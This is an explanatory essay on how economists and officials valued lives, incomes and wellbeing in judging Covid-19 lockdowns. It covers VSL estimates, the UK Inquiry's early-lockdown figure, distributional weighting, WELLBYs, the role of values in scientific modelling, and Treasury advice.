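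No line of the model multiplies deaths by a value of a statistical life (VSL), but one sits inside its objective. The government chooses the policy that gives people the greatest lifetime wellbeing, and someone who dies loses all the wellbeing of the weeks to come. A typical person spends $1,115 a week and works 28 hours. The model scores that week as the natural logarithm of the spending, about 7.0, minus 0.5 for the effort of working, which makes 6.5. One more dollar would add 1 ÷ 1,115 to the score, so the week is worth as much as 6.5 × $1,115, or roughly $7,270. Discounted at about 4% a year, all the weeks ahead count as 1,274:

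$7,270 × 1,274 ≈ $9.3 million

Eichenbaum and colleagues chose the discount rate to produce this value of life because it matches the values American agencies use. They report that reasonable changes to this value don't alter their conclusions, but it still affects how strict the best policy is. That policy lowers consumption by a further 15 percentage points, or about $2.9 trillion in the first year, which is some $6 million for each death prevented. If the value of life were set well below $6 million, the model's best policy would be milder.

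The scoring also gives zero to a person who spends $1 a week and does no work, the same score as someone who is dead. The model does not distinguish people by age. Its 0.5% death rate comes from South Korean data that exclude the oldest people because few of them work, although they accounted for most of the deaths.

The British Treasury declined to use models of this kind because their results are sensitive to their assumptions. The economists at the Economics Observatory reply that officials who reason without a formal model still make the same assumptions, only less visibly. In their view, joint models would have warned against Eat Out to Help Out, the British scheme that subsidised restaurant meals in August 2020 and so encouraged the spread of infection.

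### The estimate of 23,000 deaths from locking down a week late

The choice of counterfactual was still causing disputes in 2026. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett, the chair of Britain's official Covid-19 Inquiry, stated that a lockdown one week before 23 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The higher of Herby and colleagues' estimates is that lockdowns prevented that many deaths in the whole of Europe.

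The figure comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which fitted an epidemic model to English data on deaths, hospital patients and tests. In the model, locking down a week earlier lowers first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later raises them to 132,800.

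In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the Inquiry's summary presented the estimate of 23,000 deaths. Its letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, criticises the claim that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. It also reports Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, as confirming that the counterfactual started both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government announced on 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 deaths are therefore the estimated effect of delaying both sets of measures by a week, but the summary attributed them to the delay in lockdown alone.

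The estimated benefit of an earlier lockdown depends heavily on whether voluntary distancing also starts earlier. In a rival study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) stated that they moved both earlier, and found 34,000 fewer deaths. They estimated that daily cases grew by 21% a day at first and by 6% a day under voluntary distancing, then shrank by 4% a day under lockdown. At those rates, starting both measures a week earlier cuts later daily cases by about 80%, because it replaces a week of 21% growth with a week of decline. Starting only the lockdown a week earlier replaces a week of 6% growth instead, which cuts later cases by about 50%.

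Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" had been too definite. He stood by the broader finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, because that finding relied on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, had already raised a more basic objection. Knock's team let the trend in transmission change on only 12 dates, chosen to match government announcements and measures. When Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a flexible curve and corrected some of its timings, they found that infections probably began to fall some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the model gives no sound basis for estimating deaths under a different timetable. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*,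 had reached a similar result from death records, and found that fatal infections in Sweden, which had no such lockdown, began to fall only a day or two later than in the UK.

If voluntary measures were enough to turn the epidemic around, starting them sooner would still have saved lives, with or without a lockdown. Hallett similarly said that earlier restrictions might conceivably have made the lockdown unnecessary.

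Arnold and colleagues also estimated that acting a week earlier could have cut the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. In that case, acting earlier would have saved both lives and output, and the case for it would not depend on pricing a death. But Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could lead to a larger second wave, which a count that stops on 1 July leaves out.

### Costs and benefits that studies entered at zero

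Most of the studies counted lost output as the only cost of lockdowns. They therefore valued lost schooling, loneliness, delayed medical care and lost liberty at zero. They also left avoided long COVID and grief out of the benefits of preventing infections. Some of these omissions are due to missing data, while others reflect a judgment about what should count. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the item would have been included if the data were perfect.

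To measure the harm from delayed care, researchers could count the cancers that doctors found late and value the lost years of life in the same way as years lost to COVID-19. They would still need to estimate how much care would have been delayed without a lockdown. Hallett found that the message to stay at home discouraged people from seeking help they needed. But hospitals full of COVID-19 patients would also have had to turn people away, so lockdown may have protected patients with other illnesses compared with an uncontrolled epidemic.

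The health effects of a recession are harder to measure because they take years to appear. Wood and Wit associate the 2008 slump with at least 9 million lost years of life in Britain, three times the loss they cite for a barely controlled COVID-19 epidemic. They use this to indicate the scale of the risk, since nobody could know what the 2020 slump would do. They also cite a UNICEF estimate that containment measures in India led to about 150,000 extra child deaths. A cost-benefit analysis should count such harms against lockdown only to the extent that lockdown caused them, rather than fear or the virus.

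Data on long COVID were also missing, since in the spring of 2020 nobody knew how many people would stay ill or for how long. *The Swedish COVID-19 approach* describes both long COVID and the effects of lockdown on mental health as even harder to estimate than excess deaths. Loneliness harmed many people, but some people's mental health improved markedly during lockdown, according to the charity MQ Mental Health Research in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a narrative review looking at the health impacts*. An estimate of the average effect on mental health would have to include them too.

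Schooling involves both kinds of omission. Economists can estimate how much a lost term reduces a child's later earnings, though they must wait decades to check. Earnings data can't measure the value of a year of ordinary childhood for its own sake. School closures also show why each part of a lockdown should be assessed separately. In Sweden, keeping schools open seems to have had little effect on the spread of the virus. If closing schools prevents few infections, the harm outweighs the benefit even when learning is given a low value, however effective the other lockdown measures are.

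Whether to count lost liberty is mainly a value choice. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that analysts should count as a cost of lockdown the lost freedom to move and meet, including the last chance to see a dying grandfather. It gives no dollar figure. Analysts of ordinary safety rules also ignore such losses, but those losses are usually small, such as the nuisance of a childproof cap.

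The Canadian economist Douglas Allen did try to put a figure on lost freedom in a 2021 critical review of lockdown studies, where he also argued that many of the studies overstated the benefits by ignoring voluntary behaviour. He borrowed a method from the economist Bryan Caplan, based on how much of a normal year people would give up to avoid a year under lockdown. If the average answer were two months, the loss from a 69-day lockdown of 67 million people would be equivalent to 2.1 million years of life. That is nearly half of the 4.4 million years that Miles and his colleagues allowed in their most favourable case. If the average answer were two weeks, the loss would be about 490,000 years.

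Herby and colleagues say their work differs from Allen's because they searched the literature systematically and pooled the results. Allen's way of pricing freedom has a different problem, since the answer depends on whom one asks and when. People who would have stayed home anyway lose little from an order unless they mind being compelled, and whether to count that resentment is a value choice.

The VSL reflects people's concern for their own safety, so it largely leaves out their families' grief. Including that grief would increase the benefit of preventing a death, but it would also make the death of someone with a large family count for more than the death of someone who lives alone. Lockdowns also caused grief by keeping relatives from deathbeds, and an analyst who counts prevented grief as a benefit should count this grief as a cost.

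## How income and inequality change the value of a life saved

Lockdown reduced the incomes of both cleaners and bankers, and most of the studies added those losses together as if a dollar mattered equally to both. Income also affects the value placed on the benefits, because how much people would pay for safety depends on how much they have.

Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom (2021), in *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, calculated what Americans would pay to avoid a year's risk of dying from the virus. In their model, a person over 65 in the poorest fifth, on $16,250 a year, faces a risk of about 5% and would pay $6,200. A person over 65 in the richest fifth, on $152,750, faces a third of that risk and would pay nearly $119,000. That works out at about $125,000 per death prevented for the poorer group and $7.3 million for the richer one. The poorer group would pay less because they have less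 money left after food and rent, not because they care less about living.

American agencies use one average value of a statistical life (VSL) for everybody, which hides how the value varies with income. Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, gives an example in *Rethinking Benefit-Cost Analysis for COVID-19* (The Regulatory Review, 2020). If a woman's own VSL is $5 million and the average is $10 million, she would pay $50 to cut her risk by 1 in 100,000, but the analyst counts her benefit as $100. If the rule that protects her adds $80 to her bills, the analysis shows her gaining $20, although by her own valuation she loses $30. Using the average makes poor people's lives count as much as rich people's, but unless somebody else pays, it can also justify making poor people buy more safety than they want.

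### Comparing deaths across countries

Analysts who compare countries usually give each one its own VSL, so the differences show. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, Viscusi's study, starts from an American value of $11.4 million and adjusts it for income:

VSL in a country = US VSL × (income per person there ÷ US income per person)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity of the VSL. Viscusi's main estimates use 1, but some research finds higher values for poorer countries:

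| Country | VSL at ε = 1 | VSL at ε = 1.2 | VSL at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $8.8 million | $8.4 million | $7.8 million |
| Thailand | $1.2 million | $0.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Bangladesh | $240,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 |

If the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises in proportion to income (an elasticity of 1), one American death is valued the same as about 48 deaths in Bangladesh. At an elasticity of 1.5, it is valued the same as 285. In Viscusi's first estimate, which covered the first half of 2020, the United States had 25% of the world's recorded COVID-19 deaths and 41% of their cost. By January 2023, it had 17% of the deaths and 43% of the total cost of $29.4 trillion. Using the American VSL for every country would raise the total to $75.8 trillion and lower the American share of the cost to 17%.

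Viscusi notes that the world total hardly depends on the elasticity, since it drops by only 18% when ε rises from 1 to 1.5. The same change cuts the cost of deaths in the poorest quarter of countries by 84%, but this barely affects the total because those countries make up less than 1% of it to begin with.

He responds to the objection that all lives are equally valuable by saying that the figures measure what each society would pay to reduce risk, not the moral worth of its people. He adds that his values for other countries are generally higher than the ones their own governments use. This is a fair defence when Bangladesh is deciding how to spend its own money, since using a VSL of $11 million would commit a poor country to safety measures it couldn't afford. The defence is weaker when the figures are added into a world total. Anyone who used them to decide where donated vaccines should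 go would send the vaccines to rich countries first.

In *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries*, Barnett-Howell and Mobarak (2020) asked whether poor countries should copy the lockdowns of rich ones. They combined Imperial College's death projections for each country with VSLs like Viscusi's, and estimated that cutting contacts by 45% was worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the United States and about 15% in Bangladesh.

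They list the lower VSL of poor countries among the reasons for the gap, but it can't explain much of the gap. If the VSL is proportional to income, a country with a tenth of the income has a tenth of the VSL, and the difference cancels out when the benefit is expressed as a share of GDP. The gap comes mostly from differences in age and hospital capacity. Only 3% of people in low-income countries are over 65, against 17.4% in high-income ones, so an uncontrolled epidemic would kill 0.39% of Bangladeshis and nearly 0.8% of Americans. Slowing the epidemic also saves fewer lives where hospitals would run out of beds anyway.

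The costs of lockdown also differ between rich and poor countries. A labourer who lives on each day's wages can't work from home, and governments often can't send such workers money because they have no record of them. Barnett-Howell and Mobarak cited research that linked a 1% fall in GDP to between 0.24 and 0.40 more infant deaths per 1,000 births. They quoted an Indian building worker with five people to feed who knew the risk of the virus but could not watch his children go hungry. They concluded that the net benefit of lockdown in poor countries was unclear, not that lockdown was wrong there, and they wanted governments to consider masks, handwashing, isolation of the elderly, and deliveries of food and cash.

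Their projections leave out the higher rates of chronic illness in poor countries, which could raise deaths, and assume that people everywhere follow the rules equally well. They also admit that poor people may accept danger for little pay out of necessity rather than choice, in which case a low VSL partly measures poverty.

### Adding up wellbeing instead of money

The main alternative is a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by combining everyone's wellbeing. An analyst estimates each person's lifetime wellbeing, *w*, from things like income and length of life, and then adds up. The utilitarian formula takes the plain sum:

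W = Σ w

The prioritarian formula gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. A common version, which Ferranna and her co-authors use, is:

W = Σ g(w), where g(w) = w^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or ln w if γ = 1

The parameter γ sets how much priority the formula gives to people who are worse off. The formula is utilitarian when γ is 0. When γ is 1, a small gain to someone with half the lifetime wellbeing of another person counts twice as much as the same gain to that other person. When γ is 2, it counts four times as much.

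A hypothetical example shows how the methods can give different results. An engineer earns $72,000 a year and a warehouse packer earns $9,000. Both are 40 and expect to live to 80. Suppose each year of life scores one point for every doubling of income above a bare minimum of $4,500. The engineer gets 4 points a year and the packer gets 1, so their lifetime totals are 320 and 80, and they would lose 160 and 40 points by dying now. An extra dollar this year adds about 0.00002 points to the engineer's total and 0.00016 to the packer's. Dividing each person's loss from death by the points an extra dollar adds gives VSLs of $8 million and $250,000.

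The government can afford to ventilate one place: the engineer's office, the packer's warehouse, or the train that both take to work.

| Ventilate | Cut in engineer's risk | Cut in packer's risk | Value by individual VSLs | Utilitarian gain | Prioritarian gain (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 10 in 10,000 | none | **$8,000** | 0.160 | 0.0005 |
| Train | 8 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | $6,650 | **0.168** | 0.0009 |
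| Warehouse | none | 20 in 10,000 | $500 | 0.080 | **0.0010** |

The office ranks first under individual VSLs, the train under the utilitarian sum, and the warehouse under the prioritarian sum. The warehouse would also rank first under a single average VSL, because ventilating it prevents the most deaths. But using an average corrects only the value placed on the risk. If the packer had to pay for the ventilation, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still give each of the packer's dollars the same weight as one of the engineer's.

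The utilitarian formula also gives more weight to people with higher incomes. It treats the engineer's death as four times as bad as the packer's because each year the engineer would lose contains four times as much wellbeing. People who object to pricing the lives of the rich above those of the poor may object to this formula too.

An analyst can also get the utilitarian answer in monetary terms by multiplying the packer's dollars by eight. The packer's VSL then counts as $2 million, a quarter of the engineer's. Economists call such multipliers distributional weights, and *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* treats them as a practical step from one method to the other.

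### How the formula changes the case for lockdown

Adler (2020), in *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?*, argues that the VSL fails even the compensation test (Kaldor-Hicks efficiency), the standard that economists use to defend it. A policy passes this test if the winners could compensate the losers, which depends on what people would really pay. Adler finds that a 50-year-old with an income of $60,000 would pay at most $47,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, while the VSL values removing that risk at $90,000. Hammitt gets much the same result.

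He then simulated an American population in which stricter distancing lowers GDP further and saves more lives, until an 80% loss of GDP removes the risk altogether. Using the VSL, every degree of distancing up to that extreme is better than doing nothing, but by the compensation test, any degree that costs 37% of GDP or more is worse. This problem would arise even if everyone had the same income.

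Adler also finds that the utilitarian and prioritarian formulas both recommend much milder distancing than the VSL does, since richer people's VSLs are high partly because a dollar matters less to them. He would like agencies to replace cost-benefit analysis with social welfare functions, which he admits is radical. If they don't, he would like them to calculate what people would actually pay.

Ferranna and her co-authors tested how much depends on who bears the cost. In their model, the government either lets the virus spread, which kills 0.67% of Americans, or prevents every death with a year of strict control. They calculated the largest loss of GDP at which control is still worthwhile. Here poorer people die at higher rates, and only people under 65 lose income:

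| Who bears the cost of control | Cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian | Prioritarian (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the poor | 36.8% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 36.8% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| Mostly the rich | 36.8% | 40.9% | 40.0% |

The cost-benefit column stays the same however the costs are divided, because that method ignores who pays. Yet if control cost 36.8% of GDP and the burden fell mildly harder on the poor, the poorest fifth would lose 79% of their income and the richest fifth 26%. The cost-benefit limit rises to 44.7% if rich and poor die at the same rate, because more of the lives saved belong to people who would pay a lot to reduce their risk of death.

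Concern for the poor supports a strict lockdown if the rich pay for it and counts against one if they don't. Generous unemployment benefits can determine whether the same lockdown is judged worthwhile, and both the utilitarian and prioritarian welfare formulas strongly favour such transfers. When vaccines are scarce, cost-benefit analysis using individual values for a life saved puts the wealthy first. The utilitarian formula favours whoever gains the most wellbeing, and the prioritarian formula shifts doses further towards the young and the poor. Poor old people still come first under the prioritarian formula because their risk is so much higher.

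These results depend on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. In the model, $1.13 for someone in the poorest fifth does as much good as $100 for someone in the richest fifth. With γ at 2, 30 cents is enough. The rate comes from evidence on how people handle risks to their own income. Using it to compare one person's dollar with another's is a value judgment, and a slower decline would bring the figures in the columns closer together. The model also assumes that an uncontrolled epidemic does no economic harm, which exaggerates the conflict between lives and income.

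Giving strong priority to the worse off can even weaken the case for controlling the pandemic. Some of the worst-off people in the model die young from other causes that year, so they lose income to the lockdown and gain nothing from it.

The choice of formula matters less for some decisions. *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic* (Adler, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) models repeated lockdowns over two years for eight age groups and five income groups. It compares starting a lockdown when COVID-19 patients fill 30% of intensive care beds with starting one at 70%. Starting early ranked higher with both moderate and very strong priority for the worse off.

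In the model, moving from a loose lockdown to a moderate one hurt younger and poorer groups. Tightening it further left every group better off than under the moderate lockdown, because the economy could restart sooner, so the strict lockdown ranks above the moderate one however the groups are weighted. However, the model doesn't include uncertainty about the virus, and the advantage of starting a lockdown early was no longer clear with a milder, more contagious strain.

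### Measuring lockdown in life satisfaction

Layard, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *When to Release the Lockdown?*, measured everything in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person for one year. Average life satisfaction in Britain is about 7.5, so a lost year of life counts as about 7.5 WELLBYs.

They compared ending Britain's lockdown on the first of each month with ending it a month later. These are the results in thousands of WELLBYs:

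| Effect of ending lockdown on this date | 1 May | 1 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 480 | 660 | 860 |
| Less unemployment | 790 | 820 | 840 |
| Better mental health | 200 | 230 | 260 |
| Confidence in government | 90 | 130 | 220 |
| Schooling | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| COVID-19 deaths | −1,580 | −1,580 | −1,580 |
| Road deaths, commuting, emissions, air quality | −300 | −300 | −300 |
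| Net benefit | −270 | 10 | 330 |

The net benefit becomes slightly positive for a release on 1 June, though Layard and his co-authors put the best date around mid-June. They call the numbers purely illustrative.

The deaths line assumes that each extra month of lockdown saves 35,000 people with six years left to live. At 7.5 WELLBYs per year of life, that is 1.575 million WELLBYs (35,000 × 6 × 7.5). The income line relies on surveys in which a 1% rise in income goes with 0.002 more points of satisfaction. Unemployment outweighs lost income in May and June because, for each year someone is out of work, that person loses 0.7 WELLBYs on top of the effect of lost pay, and other people lose 2.1 through the fear that unemployment spreads.

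Small changes in the assumptions move the date when release becomes worthwhile. If the victims had five years left instead of six, a release on 1 May would almost break even. Some research suggests that people regard a life at 2 out of 10 as no better than death. Measuring from 2 instead of 0 makes a year of life worth 5.5 WELLBYs, and a 1 May release then shows a net gain of about 150,000 WELLBYs. The table also seems to contain an error, since it lists carbon emissions at 70,000 WELLBYs a month where the text has 7,000. Correcting it strengthens the case for 1 June but doesn't make 1 May worthwhile.

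The method also implies the figure of £750,000 per year of life that Miles and his colleagues attacked. For someone with an income of £20,000, a 1% loss is £200 and reduces wellbeing by 0.002 WELLBYs. Taking £750,000 in small amounts from many people with that income reduces wellbeing by 7.5 WELLBYs, the same as the loss of a year of life. The figure is so high because surveys find that money adds little to life satisfaction. Since satisfaction depends on percentage changes in income, the method also gives more weight to a pound lost by a poor person, and the calculation is broadly utilitarian.

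### Objections to adding up at all

Each of these methods lets enough small losses outweigh a death. An essay on the pandemic in Practical Ethics, an Oxford University philosophy blog, questions this reasoning. It starts from the economist Nick Bloom's calculation that confinement and economic trauma could shorten life by a year. A critic of aggregation denies that ten people each losing a year is as bad as one person losing ten, because nobody in the group suffers the ten-year loss.

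On this view, one should compare people's claims one at a time. Suppose a lockdown costs each of 100,000 people $100 and saves one life. Losing $100 is far less bad for any one of them than dying would be for the person saved, so the lockdown should go ahead, even if it costs a million people $100 each. Taken strictly, the rule would also require a speed limit so low that nobody died on the road.

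Under a milder rule, many losses can together outweigh another loss only if they are similarly serious. Hunger and missed cancer diagnoses could then count against COVID-19 deaths, but cancelled holidays could not, however many there were. This would remove much of the lost output from the cost of a lockdown.

The comparison also depends on whether it is made before or after the epidemic. Beforehand, nobody knows who will die, so each person has a small risk of death to weigh against a loss of income. Comparing claims on that basis gives results closer to those of willingness to pay. Afterwards, some people are dead and others are poorer, and the claims of the dead seem to far outweigh those of the living.

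Other critics start from rights and duties. The Brocher Foundation's *Brocher 2022 Summer Academy Program* (2022) notes that respect for human dignity doesn't fit easily into cost-benefit analysis. One might hold that a government owes special protection to care home residents and prisoners, who can't choose whom they share a building with, regardless of how much they would pay for it. But the rights to work and to see one's family weigh against lockdown. LPE Project's *The Value of a Statistical Life* argues that democratic institutions should decide what a society values, rather than individual market choices.

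The usual reply is that nobody can avoid the trade-off, which is also the reason economists give for pricing risks at all. The Regulatory Review's *COVID VSLs and the Undervaluation of Pandemic Risk* (2020) describes the choices between lives, health and money as tragic but necessary, and recommends the VSL as a starting point. Grill and Dawson (2015), in *Ethical Frameworks in Public Health Decision-Making*, make the related point, without using prices, that choosing one policy over another, or doing nothing, is always an ethical decision if it affects people's wellbeing differently.

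This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that refusing to calculate frees them from responsibility for harm, since some people lose whether pubs reopen or stay shut. But it doesn't follow that the government has a price in mind, or that the price implied by its decision is right. Layard and his colleagues nevertheless infer a price from the lockdown. They calculate that at £25,000 per year of life, lockdown would have been worth less than 2% of GDP, so at that price Britain should never have locked down. Because the public supported it, they conclude that the public values a year of life at more than £25,000. But people may have backed the lockdown for other reasons, such as fear for themselves or a sense of duty to the old, and many of them probably had no idea how much it would cost.

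The reply also doesn't show that values should come from willingness to pay, or that losses to different people should be added together. Someone who always protects the most vulnerable first also makes trade-offs, and an economist could calculate a price per life from each one. Those prices would vary from case to case, which the economist would call inconsistent. The criticism has some force, because with a fixed budget, spending $20 million to save a life in one place while refusing to spend $1 million to save one elsewhere means that more people die. A defender of the duty has to say that some of those deaths are worth accepting so that the government meets its obligation to the people it owes protection.

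## Why value choices stay hidden in models and official advice

Economists who studied lockdowns usually stated what value they had put on a death or a year of life, so other economists could challenge it. Ministers and the public often hear only the conclusion. Some philosophers think scientists can't keep value choices out of their results. Others think scientists can report probabilities and leave every such choice to the officials they advise.

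### Whether modellers can leave values to officials

The American philosopher Richard Rudner set out the first view in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people demand far more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

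The same reasoning applies to a modeller who has to decide whether to warn a minister that hospitals will run out of beds. If she wants to keep the expected harm from mistakes as low as possible, she should warn when:

probability of running out > harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed warning)

If a missed warning is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an adviser should speak up whenever the probability that the threat is real is above 10%. If the two are equally bad, she should wait until it passes 50%. Epidemiology can supply the probability, but not the judgement that one mistake is nine times as bad as the other.

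Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. In his view, the modeller can tell the minister that the probability is 30% and let him decide whether that is high enough to act on. Jeffrey added that scientists can't foresee every use of their results, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. Rudner had already argued that stating a probability of 30% means accepting a hypothesis about the strength of the evidence, so the scientist must still judge whether there is enough support to accept it. Jeffrey's defenders say that being 30% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence.

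Heather Douglas moved the argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas looked at studies of whether dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and disagreed about how many showed tumours.Iftumours are recorded on borderline slides, the result could be needless regulation, and if those slides are recorded as healthy, a cause of cancer could be missed. Anyone who later calculates a probability of cancer from those counts relies on the pathologists' decisions, usually without knowing about them. Douglas thought values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but cannot serve as evidence for what they would like to believe.

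Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for instance by giving a range instead of a single figure. Hedging removes some of the disputed judgements but makes the answer less informative, and the modeller still has to choose which question to answer.

### Value choices in a vaccination model

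In *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (2021), Stephanie Harvard, Eric Winsberg and colleagues examined one model and argued that scientific criteria alone can seldom settle the decisions that go into building a model. Harvard and Winsberg later distinguished deciding what is true from deciding what to represent. Leaving long COVID out of a model, for example, introduces no false claim about it, but may make the model a poor guide for someone who cares about it.

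An invented example shows how far Jeffrey's reply goes. A government has too few doses for everyone and can start with the oldest people or with workers who meet many others:

| Who goes first | Deaths | Years of life lost | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest people | 1,000 | 15,000 | 400,000 |
| Workers | 1,200 | 12,000 | 250,000 |

Vaccinating the oldest people first prevents more deaths, while vaccinating workers first prevents more infections and saves more years of life, because the people who still die are older. A modeller might report an 80% probability that vaccinating the oldest first leads to fewer deaths. That could be accurate and would still steer a minister towards that plan, because the modeller chose to report deaths rather than infections or years of life.

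The modeller could instead report all three outcomes with a probability for each and leave the minister to choose between them. Jeffrey therefore has the better case about how modellers should present results. But Rudner and Douglas have the better case about how models are built, because the minister can only weigh what the model includes. If it groups warehouse packers and lawyers together as working adults, nobody can use its results to decide whether packers should go first, whatever weight they give to packers' lives.

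### A default number copied from guidance

Analysts make most value choices by taking a number from an official manual. In the United States the main manual is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to agencies that analyse regulations. The 2003 version contains the advice against varying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by age and sets two standard discount rates, 3% and 7% a year.

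OMB based the 3% on the average return on ten-year government bonds since 1973, which had been 3.1% a year after inflation. The 7% was its estimate of the average pre-tax return on private investment. Both figures describe markets, which doesn't establish that a government should use them to decide how much less a benefit counts because it comes later. Some economists think it should, since money not spent on a policy could earn that return. Others object that bond prices reflect how investors treat their own money, not what people today owe to people in the future.

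The 3% rate recurs throughout the pandemic literature. Thunström's and Robinson's teams both use it in their calculations and say so. But someone who reads only the resulting figure, such as $3.37 million for the death of an older person with nine years left in the earlier example, would not guess that it depends on what bonds paid in the 1980s.

In November 2023 OMB repeated the bond calculation with newer data and lowered the standard rate to 2%. It dropped 7% as a default and told agencies to account for effects on private investment separately. It also let them give more weight to poorer people's dollars, using a formula that gives a weight of about 2.6 to a dollar that goes to someone on half the median income. The new version took effect for most final regulations on 1 January 2025. On 31 January, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text.

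| Discount rate | Version of Circular A-4 | Value today of $1 million in 30 years | Value of a death with nine years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2023 | $552,000 | $2.98 million |
| 3% | 2003, restored in 2025 | $412,000 | $3.37 million |
| 7% | 2003, restored in 2025 | $131,000 | $4.89 million |

The last column continues the same example, with a VSL of $10 million. If an analyst uses this method to judge a lockdown that closes schools, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% adds 34% to the cost of the earnings that pupils will lose 30 years later, and takes 11% off the benefit of preventing the older person's death. Both changes make the lockdown look worse, although the evidence about the virus and schools is the same.

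Part of the 2023 change was factual. Bond yields had fallen, so the restored 3% rate is out of date even by OMB's original method. The rest was a choice about what to count and how much weight to give it, which a new administration was entitled to reverse. Standard rates are useful because they stop an agency from picking whichever rate favours its rule and let readers compare rules. OMB made both changes openly, but the choice becomes hidden when an analyst cites the circular for the rate and readers assume that someone has measured it.

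### Separate advice on health and the economy

During the pandemic, the British government split the work much as Jeffrey would have wanted. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a body of outside scientists and officials, advised on the epidemic, and the Treasury advised on the economy. Beckett (2023), the Treasury's chief economic adviser, wrote in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the chancellor's role was to represent economic and fiscal considerations, and that it was "ultimately the role of the Prime Minister" to balance the government's aims. Rishi Sunak, chancellor in 2020, described the same division in his testimony (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023) and called the balancing "an impossible job".

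Leaving the value choice to an elected leader is easy to defend if the leader gets health and economic advice in a form he can compare, but Boris Johnson, then the UK prime minister, did not. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, SAGE's remit didn't extend to economic consequences, and the government set up no equivalent body for economics. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that there was no estimate of the economic cost, in jobs or output, of any lockdown, or of the cost of not locking down. One reason was that the Treasury didn't think it could identify a suitable counterfactual.

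In September 2020 ministers were considering a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to slow the autumn wave. Treasury officials told Sunak in a briefing that the lockdown would be "catastrophic" for the economy and advised him to "push back strongly". They gave no analysis of what would happen to the economy without a lockdown, when infections and deaths would rise further. This omission had already biased the comparison against a lockdown before the question reached Johnson. In October he wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

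According to Beckett's evidence, Treasury officials compared looser and stricter strategies in May 2020, and by August they had joined an epidemic model to an economic one. This contradicts Dominic Cummings, who told the Inquiry that the Treasury never modelled the economy in different scenarios while he was Johnson's adviser. The first results from the joined models suggested there might be a "sweet spot" if the government advised people to take precautions instead of ordering them to. Sunak's office then asked for tests with different assumptions about transmission, death rates and immunity. The new results included estimates of excess deaths, and showed a much greater risk of a materially worse health outcome under advice than under orders.

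Calling a strategy a "sweet spot" involves a value choice, because it depends on how many extra deaths a given gain in output is worth. The officials stressed that their modelling was preliminary and that nobody could draw firm conclusions from it. But it did compare deaths with output, which the September briefing did not.

Hardly anyone outside the government could check such work. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that the Treasury had shared almost none of its analysis externally, even with trusted experts. Its April 2023 report is part of the evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). In October 2021, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote "No evidence, no transparency, pure dogma" in his private notes about a Treasury claim that new restrictions would cost £18 billion, The Independent reported. He told the Inquiry that he had probably written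 this late at night in frustration, but that it had been hard to know what modelling was behind the Treasury's assertions.

The Treasury had reasons for keeping its analysis private. Beckett argued that gloomy projections could come true by unsettling financial markets and reducing jobs and investment. The danger was real in March 2020, when, by Sunak's account, the government's borrowing costs tripled in about a week and a bond auction failed to raise the money it needed. Lombardelli also pointed out that Britain already has an established system for economic analysis, according to Civil Service World's *Science adviser sounded alarm over Treasury modelling, Covid Inquiry told*. The Bank of England and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, both publish projections. These are good reasons for care with borrowing forecasts, but much weaker reasons for not telling people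 which harms officials counted and how they weighed them.

From May 2020 the government published SAGE's papers but kept most of the economic advice private. The Inquiry thought this could have given the public the mistaken impression that ministers were acting on science alone, although economic considerations weighed heavily in the reopening that summer.

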